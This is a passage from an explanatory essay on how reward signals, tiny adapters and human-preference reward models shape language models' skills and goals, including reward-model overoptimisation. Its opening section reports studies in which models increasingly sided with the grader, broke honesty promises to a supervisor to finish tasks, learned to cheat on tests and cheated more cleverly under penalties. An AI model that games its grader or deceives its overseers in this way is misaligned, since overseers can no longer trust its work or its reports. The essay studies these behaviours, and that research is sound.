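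They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed little.

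The researchers also tested for something more serious than programming style. A model promised its supervisor to be honest and then had to break the promise to complete a task. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
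| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The documents also seem to have made the models more honest overall, probably because they mentioned honesty so often, so the difference between the columns is better evidence than either column alone.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on its tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. But reinforcement learning may not always produce this trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the trend.

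A model may also seek reward in some situations and not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed only when the prompt said a grader would score the answer and the grader was clearly visible. This differs from cases where narrow training changes a model's whole character.

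### Whether more reward data helps

In CoinRun, more varied training improved the agent's goal because an agent that always ran to the right lost points whenever the coin was elsewhere. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model whose goal is to get whatever the grader rewards will earn a high reward in every training task if it predicts the grader correctly, so adding more kinds of tasks doesn't penalise it.

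A grader's mistakes favour the goal of pleasing the grader over the goal of doing what users want. If the grader scores one task in a hundred wrongly, about 1,000 of every 100,000 tasks give more reward to a model that pleases the grader. The other 99,000 reward both goals equally, so more data of this kind adds evidence only for pleasing the grader.

More varied reinforcement learning may add to the problem. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simplified mathematical model, proposes that it makes reward-seeking more likely because the same reasoning about reward can work across many tasks.

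Suppose a developer can run a million attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for every kind. With 10,000 kinds, it gets only 100 attempts at each. In both cases, the model could use all million attempts to get better at reasoning about what the grader rewards, if what it learns on one task carries over to others. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking beats the separate tricks once there are enough kinds of task, provided that it gives some advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as the tricks.

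The essay makes the strong assumptions that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help a model that does think about the grader. It proposes experiments, but its theoretical model had not yet been tested on real training. One commenter objected that it leaves out how hard each skill is to learn, and that arithmetic also carries over well without being a form of reward-seeking. Doing what the user asks is another general strategy. Varied training should therefore weaken narrow tricks, but it needn't favour pleasing the grader over helping the user unless the grader makes mistakes or is easier to predict than the user. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so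 that researchers can test such arguments.

Correcting the grader's mistakes would remove the evidence for the wrong goal, but the rewards would still fit both goals equally well. Penalties for cheating can have the same problem. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that penalised models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A model that never cheats and one that never gets caught both avoid every penalty, and the second may also be rewarded for undetected cheating.

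If two goals earn the same reward, which one the model ends up with depends on the tendencies it had before that training. Redwood Research compares these tendencies to the prior odds in Bayesian updating. A model that already tends to help users may keep that goal through a lot of training that rewards another goal equally, but the tendency has to come from pretraining or other earlier training.

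## Reasoning training that changes thirteen parameters

The CoinRun agent began with random weights and had to learn everything from reward. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before it receives any reward. Experiments in mathematics show that such a model may then need very few bits to improve.

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains a much smaller add-on called an adapter. For each table of weights W, the adapter has two thin tables, B and A, whose width is called the rank. The model uses W + γBA in place of W, where γ is a fixed scaling factor.

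### At most 320,000 bits

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of different sizes with full training, which adjusts every weight. In its main reinforcement learning experiments, Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, attempted each mathematics problem several times and received a reward for each correct final answer. The researchers avoided Qwen models in these experiments because their pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the reward taught them. They also tried many learning rates (the size of each training step) for every adapter, so that a poorly chosen rate would not make a small adapter look worse than it was.

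Even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest that LoRA allows, did as well as full training. The researchers had expected this from a count of bits. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt:

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits.

The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits in each. The adapter could therefore hold nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could supply. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce that training too.

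Imitation uses up an adapter's capacity much faster than training on right-or-wrong rewards does. When the researchers trained models to predict the tokens of worked examples, small adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, the smallest ones soonest. Thinking Machines estimates that such text carries about 1 bit per token, below the Oxford estimate of 3 bits for pretraining. Even at that lower rate, one worked solution of 10,000 tokens would carry as much information as 10,000 right-or-wrong rewards.

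The limit of one bit applies to the simple methods that developers use on language models. The reward function R affects an update G only through a number Adv, which records how much better the attempt did than the model's average. Hence

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv),

where "history" is the training so far. If the model never succeeds, Adv is always zero and the model learns nothing. Agents that also learn to predict what they will observe, like several of the game agents described earlier, can get far more than one bit from an attempt.

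Small adapters may also make training more stable. *Structure Over Scale*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that raising an adapter's rank above a certain threshold made some reinforcement learning runs collapse and never recover. Training by imitation had not shown this problem.

### Twenty-six bytes

Rank 1 still leaves millions of parameters, so Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter that can shrink to a single one. Each table of weights becomes

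W′ = W + UΣ(*v*₁P₁ + … + *v*ᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the frozen table W and describe the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The P's are random tables that stay fixed. Training changes only the *v*'s, and every layer of the network can share the same ones. With 13 of them, training sets 13 numbers, each of which shifts weights throughout the network in a fixed pattern. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same storage as 26 letters of plain text.

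The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. The model went through the problems three times, made four attempts at each problem every time, and received one reward per attempt, for a total of 90,000. These rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store at most 208. For comparison, the researchers also trained adapters of the same size to imitate worked solutions.

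| Parameters trained | Score after training with reward | Score after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because imitation trains the model on everything in a worked solution, including its wording and layout as well as the method. In reinforcement learning, features that help an attempt succeed appear more often in successful attempts, so their effects add up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to imitation, because the model had to copy solutions it had not written. The researchers note that the result could change if it imitated its own outputs.

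The improvement of 15 percentage points also depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues separately trained the model on a harder set of problems, and in their table for that experiment the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. Training thirteen parameters raised this to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table's baselines come from an earlier study, so a different prompt or way of marking answers might explain the difference in starting scores. The table also lists 76.0% as the starting score of a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights.

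Harder tests give better evidence, because the untrained model had more room to improve:

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of all six tests, including GSM8K | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

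On average, 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 parameters achieved 87%.

Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues say that Qwen's pretraining may have included examples similar to the test problems. If so, some of Qwen's improvement may come from recalling partly memorized solutions, which might require training only a few parameters and would be less impressive than learning to reason.

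Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. We would expect this if the idea of a goal as a short pointer also applied to skills, since a model that has already learned more needs less additional information to find the right behaviour. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

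### Choosing among things the model can already do

If reward mostly selects from existing abilities, a trained model should write nearly the same text as the original model and differ only at a few important points. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* with four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base model wrote a solution, and at each position the researchers checked which token the trained model would have preferred.

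The base and trained models disagreed on only 1–4% of tokens. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average about the second most likely. The disagreements came mainly where the base model was uncertain, with entropy 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere.

The researchers then let the base model write solutions but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, as expected, because replacing every differing token produces the text the trained model would have written. The experiment is informative because so few replacements were needed and because random alternatives at the same points did not help.

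Akgül and colleagues also built a training method without the usual reinforcement learning loop. The base model attempts a few dozen problems, and the method keeps the ones the model solves only some of the time. It then makes tokens from correct attempts more likely and tokens from incorrect attempts less likely, but only where the model was uncertain about the next token. Training takes minutes on one processor, and the results matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests. The method uses much less computation but the same kind of sparse signal, because it still depends on knowing which attempts were right.

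Studies of the models' internals also suggest that reinforcement learning changes little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features during training and found that the changes were small and mostly affected formatting features in the network's later layers. Directly adjusting these features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. According to a research round-up, *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, reinforcement learning leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for fine-tuning on examples.

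Choosing among strategies that appeared in pretraining can still be quite sophisticated. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates this from getting better at using a strategy. It finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, and that this sometimes contributes more than improving the strategies.

The trained model can have abilities the base model lacked, even if it has learned no new steps. Suppose a proof requires the right choice at 20 uncertain points, and the base model makes each of them 30% of the time. It will make all 20 in only about one attempt in 29 billion (0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹), so for practical purposes it can't produce the proof, even though every step is among its likely choices. If training makes the model reliable at all 20 points, it can produce the proof.

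Akgül and colleagues' comparison of tokens also used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and only mathematics. It doesn't show that training would still be limited to selection if it ran much longer and covered more varied tasks.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Reward provides few bits, but their relevance to the task can explain these results. Training on a page of a novel corrects the model's prediction of every word, but hardly any of those corrections help it work out how many apples are left in a basket, while a reward for the right number concerns only that task. Reward can therefore improve a model quickly, provided that the model needs only a small change.

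On this account, reinforcement learning should be slow when a network starts from scratch. If a network with 7.6 billion weights stores 2 bits in each, filling it takes about 15 billion bits. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, so filling the network would take at least 15 billion attempts, nearly 3,000 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. Few tasks need a full network, but learning English and arithmetic from such rewards alone would be hopeless.

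Evidence from smaller systems is consistent with this, including DQN's 925 hours of play on each Atari game. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes an even simpler test, in which a small untrained network had to learn to output one particular number.

| Possible numbers | Attempts when shown the answer | Attempts when told only right or wrong |
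|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

Picking one number out of 500 takes only 9 bits, yet the network needed about 600 attempts to learn them from reward, because nearly all of its early guesses were wrong and a wrong guess rules out only one number. So even when the change it needs is small, a model has to succeed often enough for the rewards to be informative, as the Qwen model did on GSM8K from the start. In an attempt to repeat the comparison with language models, only 3 of 120 runs learned the task, so that part of the test shows little.

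Developers now often prepare a model for reinforcement learning with mid-training, a stage in which it predicts text that resembles the upcoming tasks. This makes the model more likely to succeed early in reinforcement learning and leaves it less to learn from the rewards.

AlphaZero's search gave it a detailed target for every move, in addition to the one bit from each game's result, so it isn't a counterexample even though it had no pretraining.

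### Capabilities that come from reward

Step 2 of the argument traces goals to reward, but training on reward now also produces much of what AI systems can do. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* (2026) attributes most of the AI progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, said that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI sells this kind of work, so its figures may not represent the whole industry.

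A defender of step 2 could answer that reward only selects abilities, while the knowledge behind them still comes from prediction. The evidence on selection supports this, but the same answer applies to goals. If the model has learned from text what honesty and helpfulness are, reward may only have to select them, in which case prediction would have supplied most of the information in the model's goals too. If reward builds substantially new abilities, then capabilities also depend on a sparse signal. Either way, the argument can't justify attributing capabilities to the dense signal and goals to the sparse one.

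Step 3, the claim that what fewer bits have fixed generalises less reliably, also runs into trouble. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that a short update can give a stronger guarantee than a long one. When the model makes many attempts at each training problem, their bound is approximately

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy in training − √{[C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / 2*m*}.

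C is the length of the compressed update in bits, *m* is the number of training problems, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. An update of 208 bits is too small to store the answers to 7,500 problems. If it makes the model do well on all of them, it probably encodes something the problems have in common.

With C = 208, *m* = 7,500 and δ = 5%, the formula subtracts about 10 percentage points from the training accuracy. For a 3-million-parameter adapter stored at 16 bits per parameter, it subtracts more than 4,000 points, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy, though the larger adapter may still generalise well.

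To get useful guarantees, Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger adapter with reward. They then used it as the teacher for a tiny adapter and rounded each of the tiny adapter's parameters to one of five values. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's actual accuracy.

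The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as those in training. A short update to the CoinRun agent could have a strong guarantee for levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent would still run past the coin if someone moved it. An update with fewer bits can therefore make generalisation more reliable within the range of training without determining what happens outside it.

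Findings are mixed on how well skills learned from reward generalise. Zhu and colleagues cite some studies in which these skills were fragile on unfamiliar data, and another in which they generalised better than skills learned by imitation. The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation, but also "fundamental limitations". If these skills are fragile, that would count against step 4, because some of a system's capabilities would have the same weakness as its goals.

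### Dispositions as cheap as skills

A pretrained model contains dispositions as well as skills. It can write as a careful expert or a flatterer, and it can admit a mistake or hide it. If 208 bits can select a way of solving problems, they might also select a disposition, since picking one out of a million takes only about 20 bits by the log₂ *N* rule.

The hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues is a direct example, although the disposition was minor. The model gave eight answers to each of 1,600 questions, so the rewards in a run supplied at most 12,800 bits, which was enough to teach it to follow wrong hints. It didn't learn to do this when the hints in training were right only 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

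The study also includes a simulation of selection, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, in which the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits spread if they were more common among good answers and declined if they were more common among bad ones. A trait that appeared in none of the answers couldn't spread, however well it would have gone with quality. This matches the inequality for updates, in which reward can favour only what the model already does at least occasionally.

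Traits may also spread early. When Soubki and colleagues trained another model on GSM8K, internal features that correlated with correct answers grew stronger but levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps, while accuracy kept rising. The researchers didn't identify what these features represent, so they may be unrelated to anything people would call a disposition.

When two dispositions earn the same reward, the starting point matters. The essay *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a model that can complete a coding task while feeling happy or distressed, and earns the same reward either way. In its simulations, training can amplify whichever disposition was more common at the start. But in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks were varied enough. Each tenfold drop in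 its starting probability meant that the variety had to increase by roughly the same factor each time.

The claim that reward bits are all about the task needs qualifying, because training also reinforces features that merely accompany success. The program that grades a mathematics problem usually checks only the final answer, so it rewards an answer reached by cheating as much as one reached by working through the problem.

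The small number of bits needed is good news only if the reward favours the right disposition. Encouragingly, OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved results on 44 of 53 tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026). But neither that experiment nor the adapter experiments, which trained mathematics and measured correct answers, showed how few parameters or bits would be enough to produce that improvement. A closer test would reward a model for admitting its mistakes, train only 13 parameters, and then check whether it also admits mistakes in situations unlike those in training.

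A program can also compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the right one. No such program exists for most goals, such as honesty or kindness, so developers often have to start from people's judgements.

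## Human comparisons and the reward models built on them

People find it hard to score behaviour consistently, but they can usually pick the better of two attempts. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score every attempt a system makes, including the many nobody has looked at.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write, and a person would struggle to demonstrate one with a body like Hopper's. Instead, the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips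 and land upright each time.

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The robot practised, and reinforcement learning adjusted its behaviour to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A program selected pairs of clips from the robot's attempts and showed them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model assigns a number to each step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

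P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

and the loss for one comparison is −ln P(the clip the person chose). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players.

Suppose the rewards total 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 0.88. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the rewards little. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the rewards for the steps in clip 2 and lowers them for the steps in clip 1. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a mistaken answer doesn't change the model too much.

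If the person always chooses one of the two options, each comparison carries at most one bit, so training the backflip took at most 900 bits of human feedback. The reward model turned that feedback into a reward at every step.

Hopper had no pretraining, but its simulator described its body in positions and velocities, which are close to what a reward for movement depends on. On eight standard tasks of this kind, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games, where the agents saw only the screen, were harder, and 5,500 comparisons gave uneven results. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on error-free artificial comparisons never matched those trained on the real score. The games differ from the robot tasks in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that a preference takes few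 bits to teach when the learner already has the right features.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but did not learn to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

### From 5,000 comparisons to 26 million

A pretrained language model starts with far richer features than Hopper had. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people read a book excerpt and chose the best of four continuations. Training the reward model on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 of these choices gave similar results, and performance fell only with fewer than 5,000. A choice among four carries at most two bits, so about 10,000 bits were enough.

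Six years later, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million comparisons. The number grew because the newer models have to score mathematics, code, safety and factual accuracy as well as style, whereas the 2019 model scored one kind of writing.

Many of those 26 million comparisons were probably redundant. In a test with an earlier version of the data, about 290,000 carefully selected comparisons were enough for a model with 8 billion weights to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model. More careful annotation also helped. Annotators' work raised the average test score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and other tools.

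Larger pretrained models generally make better judges. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same data from four sizes of Qwen3:

| Weights in the pretrained model | Average score on seven tests | Accuracy on real users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.8% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 79.3% | 70.6% |

Other things about the pretrained model matter besides its size. A Llama model with 8 billion weights reached 77.3% on users' preferences, and *RM-R1* (2025) cites two earlier families of reward models in which those with 7 or 8 billion weights outperformed those with 20 or 27 billion. But it found steady gains with size for reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge.

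*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, doubling the model's size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

Developers can also give a model general practice at predicting preferences before they show it the comparisons they care about. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied this as a way to get by with less human feedback. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried it with 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where users' votes show which answer they preferred. They then trained a model with 72 billion weights on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum stage:

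| Comparisons after the forum stage | Users' preferences, without / with forum stage | Picking the correct program, without / with forum stage |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% / 66.7% | 70.5% / 78.8% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% / 66.9% | 75.0% / 79.5% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% / 68.9% | 82.3% / 82.4% |

With the forum stage, 7,000 comparisons gave better results in both columns than 100,000 without it. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so the rows don't isolate the effect of quantity. Even so, earlier learning replaced many comparisons, as we would expect if a preference partly refers to something the model already represents.

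Choosing which comparisons to ask for also reduces the number needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that writes 16 answers to each prompt. Its reward model has 100 slightly different scoring components, and the system asks for a comparison of the two answers on which those components disagree most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." was uninformative, while the pair "positive" and "Neutral." was more informative.

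With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that with a million comparisons it would match a conventional system trained on a billion, although that is far beyond the range they tested. Their comparisons came from a larger AI model trained on human feedback, not directly from people. The system needs fewer comparisons partly because it continually updates both the reward model and the language model, so the comparisons are between answers the language model currently gives.

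### Whether judging is the easy part

The evidence that a small amount of feedback has a large effect supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, which reverses step 4. Millidge argues that judging is easier than doing, first because a reward model often needs only a small addition to a pretrained network, even though, in Millidge's view, developers have never put serious effort into training reward models.

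Asghari and colleagues add a small scoring component to a model with 9 billion weights, and they also continue training the large model. The component's small size is good evidence that a network's features contain much of what people care about, but it can be small only because the rest of the network does most of the computation. If judging were easy in general, a small network would do it nearly as well as a large one, but Liu and colleagues found that it doesn't. Their project also went through eight rounds of annotation by people and AI models, so the claim that judging takes little effort no longer holds.

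Even if a reward model has good features, the system trained on its scores may not pursue what those features represent. The policy, the model that writes the answers, is usually a separate network and no longer uses the reward model after training. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, both models started from the same pretrained network, so they had the same features available. With earlier training methods, the policy's performance still eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal prevented the collapse without changing the features.

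Millidge next argues that judging is easier than doing, just as checking a proof is easier than writing one. The researchers recognised a good backflip immediately but couldn't have controlled the joints themselves. This advantage shrinks for difficult questions. Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the correct one of two answers to graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 50%. Their model with 72 billion weights was right 64% of the time at best. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, didn't improve with training on any of the tests that had objectively correct answers. People also struggle to judge answers to difficult questions, which is why Liu and colleagues' annotators did so much better with search engines. A proof is easy to check when there is a mechanical procedure for doing so, but most advice can't be checked that way.

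Judging a typical answer is also easier than judging the highest-scoring answer out of thousands. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one answer in 10,000. Someone who checks a few hundred answers will probably miss the error. But if a system generates 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 99.8% chance that the 60,000 include at least one wrongly given top marks.

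Wang and colleagues' forum data support Millidge's third argument, that models learn values from text. They trained one reward model only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board. It predicted users' preferences in general conversation about as accurately as a model trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%), so what it had learned about good answers also applied outside mathematics.

In the same research, more forum data made the models better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, and helped the largest model on questions with definite answers. But it didn't make models of any size better at predicting subjective preferences. The researchers think this is partly because people disagree, for example about whether a short answer is better than a long one.

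Millidge's suggestion that a system treat uncertain outcomes as bad requires a way to measure the reward model's uncertainty. One way is to measure the disagreement among Asghari and colleagues' 100 scoring components, which a cautious developer could subtract from the score. But this disagreement won't reveal mistakes that all the components make, and such mistakes are likely if the components learned from the same comparisons.

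The essay's remaining support is that people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one, and that they know what they want from early childhood, long before they can get it. But people mostly judge situations that arise in ordinary life, and rarely ones that somebody has selected from thousands because they look good. Millidge accepts that a reward model may have weaknesses that a policy could find by optimising directly against it without restraint, especially if the policy is more powerful than the reward model.

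### Optimising too hard

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports this happening with real human judgements. People at first preferred the summaries from models trained to score higher on the reward model. With further training their preference declined, and eventually people tended to like a summary less the higher the reward model scored it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model to compare pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

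They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without any change to the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. For best-of-*n*,

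KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. With *d* = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

- R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*
- R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here α represents the initial improvement and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

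For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The whole improvement is gone by *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. If a better proxy lowered β to 0.2, the peak would be a quarter higher and would come at about 1,400 answers.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Then the true quality rises, on average, half as much as the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

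Step 3 predicts this kind of failure. The proxy is accurate near its training data but becomes unreliable further away, and optimisation moves the policy away from that data.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, as judged by GPT-4. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the decline can begin before training completes one full pass through the comparisons.

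The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer exactly five points too high still ranks them all correctly, so choosing by its score does no harm. An error matters if it favours the kind of answer that optimisation tends to find. The paper also cites an analysis of selection methods in which, depending on the conditions, true quality could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

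### What postpones the decline

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at nearly the same KL, with about the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Penalizing movement away from the original policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

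More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve it at all. So, at least here, the scarcity of human judgement was a constraint.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how much the extra data helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the improvement from optimisation can't exceed

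σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The number of comparisons limits how good an answer they can identify. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers. If a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, about 2*pM* of those answers are relevant, and the comparisons can do no better than identify the best of them. The best of *m* random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln *m*) above average, which is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 draws and only 5.3 for a million.

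The rule implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to the KL a policy can usefully reach. For best-of-*n*, the KL is itself roughly the logarithm of *n*, so ten times as many comparisons support a choice among about ten times as many answers, though the quality of the chosen answer still improves very slowly.

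Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The pattern also held for the larger proxies and when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. A curve based on log *M* without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

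Variety was what mattered in CoinRun, but the experiment doesn't show whether the additional comparisons helped because they were more varied or because there were more of them. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest.

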